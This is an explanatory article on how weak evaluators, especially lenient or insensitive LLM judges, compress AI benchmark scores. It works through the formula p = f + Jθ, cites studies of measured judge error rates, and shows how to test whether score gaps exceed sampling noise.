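# Score flattening in AI benchmarks with weak evaluators

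## What a table of similar high scores can and cannot mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. Score flattening occurs when systems of different quality receive nearly the same high score on a benchmark. Small differences between the scores still make them look like a ranking, but the order may have little to do with which system does the work better. This matters because buyers use these rankings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that is particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It lists procurement among the decisions that good evaluation practice should inform.

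"Score flattening" is a description, not an established technical term. The literature uses "saturation", "score compression" and "ceiling effect", which are all broader, and uses them inconsistently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, found no agreed working definition of saturation. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed on that benchmark. If only the first condition holds, it calls this stagnation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, adds that no particular raw score marks the start of saturation, because the compression depends on which systems are compared and under what protocol. A raw score, whether 60% or 90%, therefore cannot show on its own whether a benchmark is saturated.

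### From tasks to a ranking

Benchmark makers write or collect tasks. Each system attempts them, often several times, because the same model can answer differently on different runs. An evaluator gives a verdict on each answer. A system's reported score is the average of the verdicts on its answers, and systems are ranked by that score. Other terms are also common. For example, Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls each attempt a trial and the evaluator a grader.

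The reported score is an average of the evaluator's verdicts. It matches the true success rate, which is the share of a system's answers that are correct or acceptable, only as far as those verdicts are right. Averaging a large number of wrong verdicts does not correct them.

An evaluator can be a program, an expert, a non-expert or a language model. Programs suit work whose result can be checked automatically. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python software, runs the project's tests on each proposed fix, which passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the others still do. Experts can judge work that has no such test, but they are slow and expensive. Non-experts cost less but may miss errors in fields they don't know. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the task and the answer, often with a rubric describing what each score level requires, and returns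 a verdict. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to check such a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample.

Any of these can be a weak evaluator, meaning its verdicts depend little on whether the answer is good. A program that checks only whether a file opens is weak if the buyer cares about the file's contents. Even a large, expensive language model is weak if it passes any answer that reads well.

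Evaluators also differ in the kind of verdict they give. They may pass or fail an answer, rate it on a scale, or choose the better of two. For factual tasks on which an LLM judge may lack reliable knowledge, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the judge a verified reference answer for comparison. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that LLM judges agreed far more about which of two answers was better than about what score a single answer deserved. The test was small, with 12 systems and 4 judges. Answer order also affected the judges' choices, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second.

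### The table as a buyer sees it

Suppose an insurer wants a system that answers customers' questions about their policies, and finds a benchmark with the results below. The systems and all their numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| System | Reported score | Price per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 93.6% | $0.50 |
| B | 91.9% | $0.20 |
| C | 90.2% | $0.08 |
| D | 88.5% | $0.03 |
| E | 86.8% | $0.01 |

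The reported score is the share of answers that the benchmark's evaluator accepted. From A to E, the score falls by 6.8 percentage points, while the price of a hundred thousand questions falls from $50,000 to $1,000. The insurer has not seen any of the questions or answers and does not know who or what accepted the answers. On score and price alone, E looks like a bargain, and anyone who proposes A will have to justify the higher price.

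### Four explanations

Similar high scores may mean that the systems really are about equally good. If the task is to read a renewal date off a policy document, five competent systems will all manage it, and most of the failures will come from the same few illegible scans. The insurer can then choose on price. Akhtar and colleagues state explicitly that when scores converge near the ceiling on a valid, well-designed benchmark, this may indicate that the systems have mastered the task.

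The tasks may also be too easy. The benchmark question is when a policy ends, but the insurer's customers ask whether a burst pipe in a rented flat falls under their own policy or the landlord's. All five systems do well on the easy question, and the evaluator is right to accept their answers, but A may be far better than E on the hard one. Anthropic reports a similar case at Qodo, a code-review startup. Qodo was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests, which allowed a single attempt at a coding problem, did not capture the model's gains on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built a new test, which gave a much clearer picture. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible enough.

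A weak evaluator produces the same table. System E politely and confidently tells a customer that cover for water damage starts at once, but the policy has a thirty-day waiting period. An LLM judge without access to the policy accepts this answer as well as System A's correct one. Accepting wrong answers raises the scores of the worse systems most, because they give more wrong answers.

There is decent evidence that LLM judges can be this lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled 5,000 prompts with their responses and tested 12 judge models on pairs of preferred and less preferred responses. Without a reference answer, the judges nearly always rated the preferred response highly, often above 8 out of 10, but they rated the less preferred one only slightly lower. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave the less preferred responses an average between 7 and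 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. These figures show how little the ratings moved with quality, but they do not measure how many errors the judges let through, because a less preferred response need not be wrong.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares how different judges scored the same set of candidate solutions to research-level mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used a broad part of the 1–10 scale, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger model than either, put most of its scores near 10. Since the solutions were the same, the flatness came from the judge. A wide spread does not prove that a judge is right, however, because random scores would also be spread out.

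Finally, the rating scale may be too coarse. For example, two systems correctly tell a customer that her policy covers a burst pipe, but one cites the clause and names the form to send, while the other buries the answer in five paragraphs. Both systems pass on a pass-or-fail scale, however careful the evaluator is.

Scales with more steps can lose information in a similar way. An LLM judge assigns some probability to every possible score. The usual procedure keeps only the most probable one (*TrustJudge*, 2025). For example, a judge might put 51% on a 4 and 49% on a 5 for one answer, and 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 3 for another. Both answers receive a 4, although their probability-weighted averages are 4.49 and 3.9.

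A blunt rubric can also flatten scores, and its effect is hard to distinguish from that of a weak judge. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design learning activities. The LLM judge scored every system near the maximum on criteria such as inclusivity, and the largest gap it found was less than 7% of the scale. The study describes the judge as less discerning than the expert teachers who also took part. But the teachers' numerical ratings were also inconclusive, and the judge's results resembled those ratings more than the teachers' written feedback, so the rubric is at least as likely a cause as the judge. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, Anand replaced a generic 0–5 rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and some reference answers. The share of score variation due to the systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%,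 but because several things changed at once, the increase can't be attributed to the wider scale alone.

Ulurmak and Kurban write that high scores "are not self-interpreting", and a reader who has only the table cannot tell which of these four situations produced it. System E's 86.8% could come from 868 good answers in a thousand and an evaluator that makes no mistakes, or from 500 good answers and an evaluator that accepted all of them plus 368 of the 500 bad ones. The causes can also occur together, for instance when a lenient judge marks easy tasks on a pass-or-fail scale.

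### Three uses of a score

How much this matters depends on how the insurer plans to use the score. It may want to screen out systems that fail outright, rank the good ones, or state how good they are, for example to promise customers that nine answers in ten are right. A benchmark that works for one of these uses may not work for another.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, provide a real case. They built 852 tasks from work sessions at an AI startup and scored the results in two layers. A program checked delivery: whether the files were of the right type and number, whether they opened, whether placeholders were left in them. LLM judges then rated the content. Four models, all running in the same agent software, received these scores:

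| Model | Program's delivery checks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.959 | 0.766 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.957 | 0.749 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.963 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.817 | 0.336 |

The delivery checks work well as a screen, since GPT-4.1-mini clearly stands out, but they are useless for ranking the other three models. They even put Haiku 4.5 first by a small margin, although it is well behind on the overall score. The program works correctly, but it tests whether a usable file arrived, and these three models nearly always deliver one.

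The overall scores do separate the models, but it would be rash to read 0.766 as "about three quarters right". Zhong and colleagues compared human ratings of 48 outputs with those of their main judge, Sonnet 4.6, which is also one of the models tested. On text the two agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.79. On visual material, such as slides and rendered pages, people gave an average of 0.67 and the judge 0.49, and the correlation was slightly negative. These figures are rough because there were only 24 outputs of each kind. Still, the judge's scores for visual work differ so much from human ratings that they are a poor basis for claims about its quality.

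Testers sometimes want a flat row of high scores. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that a system can still do what it used to do and should have a pass rate of nearly 100%. A drop in a regression test score signals that something has broken. Even a weak evaluator may be good enough for regression testing if the failures are obvious, like an empty reply.

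Stating how good a system is requires the most accuracy from an evaluator, because its errors can shift every score up or down without changing the order. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found overly rigid grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks that were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those bugs fixed and less restrictive agent software, the same model scored 95%. Even a correct score only measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, so the insurer would still have to ask how closely those tasks resemble its customers' questions.

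It makes sense for a buyer with such a table to work out first how much accepted wrong answers can narrow the gaps between scores, then check whether the remaining gaps exceed the noise, and then consider the consequences of choosing the cheapest of the tied systems. The next step is to test the evaluator, first with answers and systems of known quality and then on a labelled sample (answers whose quality a trusted method has established). The last step is to change the evaluation so that it separates the systems again.

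## How accepting wrong answers pulls scores together

Two numbers describe a pass/fail evaluator. Its correct acceptance rate, a, is the share of good answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad answers it accepts. For a medical screening test, a is the sensitivity and f is one minus the specificity. Together with a system's true success rate, a and f determine the system's expected benchmark score.

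### The formula

Write θ for the true success rate. A share θ of the system's answers is good, and the evaluator accepts a fraction a of these. The other 1 − θ is bad, and the evaluator accepts a fraction f of those. The reported score p is the sum:

p = aθ + f(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives a more useful form:

p = f + (a − f)θ = f + Jθ

The difference J = a − f is Youden's J statistic. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for LLM judges. It builds on Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

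In this form, f is a floor and J is a multiplier. Scores range from f, for a system that gets everything wrong, to a, for a system that gets everything right. If one system is truly 10 points better than another, the table shows a gap of 10 × J points.

In the insurer's invented example, the evaluator accepts 97% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, so J is 0.17. The true success rates of the five systems are 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. Per thousand answers, the arithmetic is:

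| System | Good answers | Good and accepted | Bad answers | Bad but accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 776 | 200 | 160 | 93.6% |
| B | 700 | 679 | 300 | 240 | 91.9% |
| C | 600 | 582 | 400 | 320 | 90.2% |
| D | 500 | 485 | 500 | 400 | 88.5% |
| E | 400 | 388 | 600 | 480 | 86.8% |

A gives twice as many good answers as E, but the true gap of 40 points has shrunk to 6.8. The evaluator accepts 160 wrong answers from A and 480 from E. More than half of the answers it accepts from E are wrong, compared with about one in six for A.

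An imperfect evaluator can overrate some systems and underrate others. Lee and colleagues point out that accepting incorrect answers raises a system's score, while rejecting correct ones lowers it. These errors cancel when the true success rate equals f / (1 − a + f), where a is the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts and f is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Below that rate the reported score is too high, and above it too low. In their example the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so the errors cancel at 75%. For the insurer's evaluator they cancel at about 96%, so it overrates all five systems, A by 13.6 points and E by 46.8.

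The judge in Lee and colleagues' example could still rank the insurer's five systems, because its J of 0.6 would spread their scores from 54% to 78%. Lee and colleagues also describe a judge that accepts every answer, so a and f are both 1, J is 0, and every system scores 100% regardless of quality. A coin toss also has a J of 0, but it gives every system about 50%. J therefore determines how flat the table is, but a flat table has high scores only if f is also high.

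### Leniency, insensitivity and noise

The gaps between scores shrink when an evaluator becomes less sensitive, meaning that a and f move closer together. Leniency alone does not shrink them, because raising a and f by the same amount raises every score equally and leaves the gaps unchanged. A strict evaluator can also flatten scores. If it accepts only 60% of good answers and 43% of bad ones, system A scores 56.6% and E scores 49.8%, the same 6.8-point gap at a much lower level. An evaluator that accepts all good answers and 40% of bad ones is more lenient, but it puts A at 88% and E at 64%, a gap of 24 points.

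A very high f forces J to be low, because a cannot exceed 1 and J therefore cannot exceed 1 − f. An evaluator that accepts 80% of bad answers can preserve at most a fifth of any true gap, even if it accepts every good answer.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, provide data that separate leniency from insensitivity. They had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench and then had the same five models judge all the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages and spreads here follow from their published scores:

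| Judge | Average score given | Highest | Lowest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.99 | 9.88 | 7.16 | 2.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.79 | 9.06 | 8.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.96 | 8.02 | 7.87 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.79 | 8.68 | 5.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.55 | 8.67 | 6.09 | 2.58 |

Gemini was the most lenient judge, and its scores also spread the five systems furthest apart. Qwen gave lower scores on average but hardly distinguished the systems. It also ranked itself in a tie for first place, although the other four judges all ranked it last.

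A judge's strictness did not follow its capability. Gemini had the highest average score across the panel and was the most lenient judge, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost as well and were strict. Strictness also changed with the benchmark, and Gemini was one of the harshest judges on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations. The spread of a judge's scores followed capability more closely. Qwen, the weakest model by consensus, gave the flattest scores on both benchmarks, and Llama, the second weakest, gave the second flattest. Five judges are too few to establish a general rule. Zhu and colleagues also had no independent ground truth, so they compared each judge with the panel average, which hides any bias that all five share.

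Leniency also didn't flatten scores in a test of customer support, which is close to what the insurer wants to buy. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 models through 500 simulated support conversations and had five LLM judges pass or fail each one. The top model's pass rate ranged from 33.8% with GPT-5.5 as the judge to 58.6% with Gemma-4-31B, but all five judges ranked that model first. Gemma-4-31B's scores for the 17 models spanned 54.8 points, compared with 32.6 for GPT-5.5's, so the more lenient judge produced the larger gaps here.

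Comparing scores from different judges is a separate problem, in which leniency matters a great deal. The three judges in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had pass rates of 63.5% (Claude), 53.6% (GPT-5.4) and 41.7% (Gemini 3.1). Their disagreements mostly reflected consistent differences in strictness. A system that scores 60% under one judge is therefore not necessarily better than a system that scores 50% under another.

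Noise, unlike leniency, is the part of an evaluator's error that raises the score on one answer and lowers it on the next. Telling the two apart takes two measures, and *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) reports both. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic graded 302 answers from three models, and five LLM judges then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The average signed error shows leniency, because scores that are too high cancel those that are too low. The average absolute error has no such canceling, so it shows how far off a judge typically is on a single answer.

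| Judge | Signed error (points) | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 |

Four of the five judges were lenient. Grok 4.3 was the least lenient of the four but had the largest absolute error, so its grades were more erratic than lenient. GPT-5.4 was nearly neutral on average but still missed the expert's grade by about 10 points on a typical answer. Some of that error may come from noise in the experts' grades, because only one expert graded each answer, and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones.

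Abdoli and colleagues think that judges undervalue subtle correct content in strong answers and give weak answers too much credit for the few surface details they get right. Such errors lower high scores and raise low ones, so this explanation suggests that some flattening took place, although neither measure shows directly whether a judge flattens the scores.

On a rating scale, random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but the remaining scatter makes it harder to tell whether a gap is real. On a pass-or-fail scale, random errors also shrink the gaps between scores. If the insurer's evaluator reversed one verdict in ten at random, it would accept 87.6% of good answers and 74% of bad ones. J would fall from 0.17 to 0.136, and the gap between A and E would fall from 6.8 points to 5.4.

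### Why evaluators accept bad answers

Real judges can have false acceptance rates close to the 80% in the example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether the feedback was valid. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but rejected invalid feedback less than 25% of the time. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the project page of the team at the National University of Singapore, gives the same two figures. These figures put a above 0.96 and f above 0.75, so J is below 0.25, and a true gap of 40 points would show as less than 10.

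Some judges did better than others, but most accepted much of the good feedback and rejected little of the bad, according to a chart on a second project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*. According to the same page, a high Elo rating, which models earn by winning head-to-head comparisons, did not predict whether a model caught invalid feedback. The human labels cover feedback from only 6 of the 14 models. Judging feedback on student code is also a narrow task, so the figures show how badly judges can perform and should not serve as default estimates for other tasks.

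Jain and colleagues also explain why such judges seem reliable. If most answers in a test set are valid, a judge that approves nearly everything will usually agree with people. When 90% of the answers are valid, approving every one gives 90% agreement but a J of zero.

So why would a capable model approve a wrong answer? A judge without a reference answer has to get its standard from somewhere. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, start from the hypothesis that its only source is its own ability to do the task, so that to grade an answer it must in effect solve the problem again. Their model is simple enough to write down in full. A task has k possible answers, of which one is right. It rests on three assumptions:

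- The judge reaches its own answer independently of the answer it is grading, and it is right with probability c, its competence.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 wrong answers.
- It accepts the answer it is grading if that answer matches its own, and otherwise rejects it.

The judge accepts a right answer exactly when it has solved the task, so the acceptance rate for right answers is a = c. It accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so the rate for wrong answers is f = (1 − c)/(k − 1). On a four-option question, if the judge is right 60% of the time, a is 0.60, f is about 0.13 and J is about 0.47. If it does no better than guessing, it is right 25% of the time, a and f are both 0.25, and J is zero, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

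Chen and colleagues measure this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For pass-or-fail verdicts, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so 0.5 is chance. They tested the theoretical model on three tasks with Claude Sonnet as the judge. On five-option research mathematics, Sonnet itself solved 26.7% of the questions, barely above the guessing rate of 20%, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions with free-text answers, it solved 56.7%, and its AUC was 0.74, against a maximum of 0.78 under the theoretical model. Four judges from other model families showed the same pattern, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57 on the mathematics and between 0.67 and 0.80 on the factual questions.

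The one exception was Claude Haiku on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it reached 0.79 although the model allows at most 0.69. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing a worked answer may help a judge solve a task it could not solve alone, or that the measure may be inflated. This test had only one attempt per question, so a judge that gave high marks to easy-looking questions would score above chance without reading the answers.

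They also warn against taking c from a published benchmark score. Sonnet scored 84.0% on GPQA-Diamond when only the questions it finished were counted, and 62.6% when unfinished questions counted as failures. On a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 54.7%.

Chen and colleagues explicitly limit their model to tasks with a single right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. The model underestimates the judge's accuracy when checking is much easier than solving, for example when a wrong unit or one broken step in a proof reveals the error.

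A larger problem is that the basic model does not produce lenient judges. In free text, the number of possible wrong answers is practically unlimited, so two independent mistakes almost never coincide, and f falls to nearly zero. The model then predicts a judge that rejects too much, the opposite of what Jain and colleagues observed. Chen and colleagues address this by dropping the assumption that mistakes are independent. If the judge and the tested system learned from similar data, both may give the same wrong answer. The false acceptance rate is then the rate at which they make the same mistake, and J is c minus that rate.

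Shared mistakes may be only part of the explanation. Suppose a judge can solve a share c of the tasks and accepts every answer on the rest. It accepts all correct answers (a = 1) and accepts wrong ones only on tasks it cannot solve (f = 1 − c), so J = c. If it can solve a fifth of the tasks, f is 0.80 and J is 0.20, very close to the values for the insurer's evaluator. This is an untested sketch, but it fits Jain and colleagues' figures well without assuming shared mistakes.

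Independent evidence supports a weaker form of the link between solving and judging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted faults in good answers, such as changing a command that deletes inactive user accounts so that it deleted all of them. They gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of revisions, one with the fault repaired and one without. It chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the fault unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed a hint. The lower figure is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, but choosing between two answers is also easier than passing or failing one.

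Grading programs accept bad answers because they test only part of the work, as the delivery checks in EnterpriseClawBench do. Laskar and colleagues also ran a rule-based checker that tested whether a support system had called the required tools and whether the conversation had ended. Ministral-8B, a small model, passed 86.8% of the time. The five LLM judges, which checked whether the system had followed the procedure and told the customer the truth, passed it 10.8% of the time on average.

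### The formula on measured error rates

Measuring a and f requires knowing which answers are right, and for long written answers that usually means paying experts. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) avoided this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* by asking questions whose answers can be computed from a database. They derived 755 questions from 45,441 records of experimental perovskite solar cells. The questions ask for results such as the median efficiency of a group of cells, the number of papers that meet a condition, or a trend over several years.

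Six systems each answered every question, giving 4,530 answers in total. All six used the same language model, Qwen3-14B, but differed in how they looked up information. One was closed-book and answered from the model's memory alone. Four searched the text of papers in different ways. The sixth also ran SQL queries on the database. Only 20.4% of all answers were correct, and accuracy ranged from 4.2% for the closed-book system to 52.6% for the one with SQL.

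Three LLM judges then graded each answer pass or fail under three conditions: with the computed reference answer, with the retrieved passages and query results, or with only the question and the answer. The table gives their pooled results, with a and J calculated from the error rates that Han and colleagues report.

| Judge | Material given | a | f | J | Reported accuracy (true: 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
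| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 8.9% | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing further | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.58 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 83.4% | 10.3% | 0.73 | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 30.1% | 0.29 | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing further | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.13 | 48.4% |
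| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 92.7% | 17.0% | 0.76 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 55.5% | 25.6% | 0.30 | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing further | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.20 | 62.1% |

In the last row, f = 0.580, J = 0.196 and θ = 0.204, so the formula gives 0.580 + 0.196 × 0.204 = 0.620, or 62.0%. Han and colleagues report 62.1%, and the difference is due to rounding. The other eight rows also agree to within 0.1 points. This agreement confirms that the numbers are consistent, but it doesn't test the formula, because the formula has to hold when the error rates and the score come from the same answers. A test would have to use the error rates from one set of answers to predict the score on another.

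The reference answer made the largest difference for all three judges. Without it, even Claude Opus 5.5 rejected almost a third of the correct answers, and the retrieved material barely helped. Han and colleagues explain that eight passages cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. But Opus also made many errors on questions about a single paper, where it accepted 35% of wrong answers without any extra material and 30% with the retrieved material. One paper may report efficiencies for its best cell, a control and several variants, and any of these looks plausible as "the" efficiency. An insurer's judge would have much the same problem if it saw an answer about a waiting period but not the policy.

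A reported average close to the true one does not show that the individual verdicts are correct. With the retrieved material, Opus reported an average of 20.8% against a true 20.4%, but only because the correct answers it rejected happened to balance the wrong answers it accepted. These errors would not balance with a different mix of systems.

The study covers only one field, its questions were built from templates, and its answers came from a single language model. Its true scores are far lower than those a typical buyer will see. The two Qwen judges were compressed versions run on one consumer graphics card. Han and colleagues have not published the questions, answers or verdicts, so others cannot check the error rates.

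### From compression to reversal

So far a and f have been the same for every system. In that case, as long as J is positive, the evaluator shrinks the gaps between systems, but the better system still scores higher on average. If Qwen3-8B had made errors at its pooled rates on both systems, it would have given the SQL system about 68.3% and the closed-book system about 58.8%. The true gap of 48.4 points would have shrunk to 9.5, and the SQL system would still have ranked first.

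Qwen3-8B ranked the closed-book system first, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were right. It accepted 91.3% of the system's wrong answers, and these acceptances alone gave the system a score of at least 87.5%. For the other five systems together, the pooled figures imply that it accepted about 50% of wrong answers. The SQL system was right 52.6% of the time, but Qwen3-8B accepted 72.3% of its wrong answers, so its score could not have exceeded 86.9% even if Qwen3-8B had accepted every right one.

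Qwen3-14B also ranked the closed-book system first when judging without a reference answer, after accepting 67.9% of that system's errors. Han and colleagues compare each judge's ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and around 0 for no relation. Without a reference answer, τ was 0.07 for Qwen3-14B, 0.20 for Qwen3-8B and 0.73 for Opus. With the reference answer, Opus reproduced the true order exactly.

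Qwen3-14B produced the closed-book answers from memory, and the two judges that accepted its wrong answers are both Qwen3 models. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that judge and system share mistakes. Shared mistakes can't be the only cause, though, because Qwen3-8B accepted more of these errors than Qwen3-14B, which was judging its own unaided answers.

Unequal error rates can also widen the gap between systems' scores. With no further information, Opus accepted 46.6% of the SQL system's wrong answers but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched text. It scored the SQL system at 66.4%, 13.8 points too high, which exaggerated the lead of a system that really was the best. Answers based on a database query tend to be wrong in ways the wording doesn't reveal, such as giving a mean in place of a median. An evaluator can therefore apply the same standard to every system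 and still have a different f for each, because the systems make different kinds of mistakes.

The weaker the evaluator, the smaller the preference for one system's kind of wrong answer needed to change which system ranks first. In the insurer's example, E overtakes A if the evaluator accepts a little over 91% of E's wrong answers while still accepting 80% of the other systems'. For B, whose true score is 10 points below A's, about 86% is enough. If the evaluator accepted just 10% of the other systems' wrong answers, it would have to accept more than 68% of E's for E to overtake A.

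## Checking whether the score gaps exceed the noise

A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and a different set of equally suitable tasks would have produced slightly different scores. Before testing the evaluator, the insurer can check whether the gaps in its table are larger than this chance variation. For pass-or-fail scores, this requires only the scores and the number of tasks.

### The standard error of a score and of a gap

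The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the average it would have over many such selections. For a pass-or-fail score p on n tasks it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an average rating, it is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by √n. If the errors of two systems are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is:

SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

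Suppose the insurer's invented benchmark has 200 tasks. The standard error is then 1.7 points for System A's score of 93.6% and 1.9 points for System B's score of 91.9%. The gap between the scores is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If many testers each drew 200 tasks and used the same evaluator, B would outscore A about one time in four, even though A's true success rate is 10 points higher.

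A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For the measured gap between A and B, it runs from −3.4 to +6.8 points. This interval includes zero, so the two systems are in a statistical tie, which means only that we can't distinguish the gap from zero with these data. Since the evaluator shrinks the true gap (its J is 0.17), the interval for the true gap is about six times as wide, ranging from B being 20 points better to A being 40 points better.

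### When the systems answered the same tasks

Adding the two squared errors is correct only if the errors are independent. Usually all systems attempt the same tasks, and several tend to fail the same hard ones. If the benchmark happens to include many hard tasks, both scores drop. This shared error partly cancels out in the gap, so a test that compares the systems task by task can detect smaller differences.

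McNemar's test checks whether the gap between two systems' pass-or-fail results exceeds the noise. It uses only the tasks that one system passed and the other failed. If neither system were better, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

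*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding models on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests for changes to a real software project. Hidden tests, rather than an LLM judge, decided whether a chain was complete. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170, a gap of 6.1 percentage points. Opus 5.5 alone completed 38 chains and Opus 5 alone completed 21, and a paired test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.036. Fisher's exact test, which uses only the two totals, gives 0.16. By the standard formulas, pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from about 4.1 points to 2.7.

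Pairing helps most when two systems succeed and fail on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 had different outcomes on only 28 chains. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash each completed 143 chains, including 41 that the other did not, so two systems with identical scores can be good at quite different things.

The insurer can run a paired test only if the benchmark's makers publish the result for every task. Even then, 200 tasks would be too few to separate A from B. In the most favourable case, B never passes a task that A fails, so the 1.7-point gap comes from about three tasks that only A passes. Three fair coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six tasks that only A passes, which at this gap would take a benchmark of about 350 tasks.

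Tasks can also be related to each other. Cuadron and Gupta's 280 chains come from 140 projects, and chains from the same project share code and tests. Cuadron and Gupta therefore also ran a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 140 projects at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap each time. The interval for Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5 runs from 0.0 to 11.9 points, so the lead is borderline. If the insurer's 200 questions concern only 20 different policies, the simple formula probably understates the noise in the same way.

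Repeating a test on the same tasks removes only some of the noise. Cuadron and Gupta ran every chain eight times. GLM-5.3 rose from 46.4% on the first attempt to an average of 51.2%, which moved it from seventh place to fifth, so single runs clearly involve some luck. But the 95% interval was 11.6 points wide for the first attempt and 11.7 for the average of eight. The second interval is wider partly because it also accounts for related chains, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit of repeating. Still, eight runs of 280 tasks give a much less precise score than one run of 2,240 different tasks would.

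### Overlapping intervals and many comparisons

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Benchmark charts often show each score with its own interval, and readers tend to treat overlap as a tie, so they miss real differences. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals overlap until the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level.

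In the insurer's table, the intervals for A (90.2% to 97.0%) and E (82.1% to 91.5%) on 200 tasks overlap, but the gap of 6.8 points has a standard error of 3.0 points and a p-value of 0.02. In Cuadron and Gupta's results, the intervals for Opus 5 (54.9% to 66.2%) and Claude Fable 5 (46.0% to 57.6%) also overlap, but the p-value is 0.041 with Fisher's test and 0.006 with McNemar's test.

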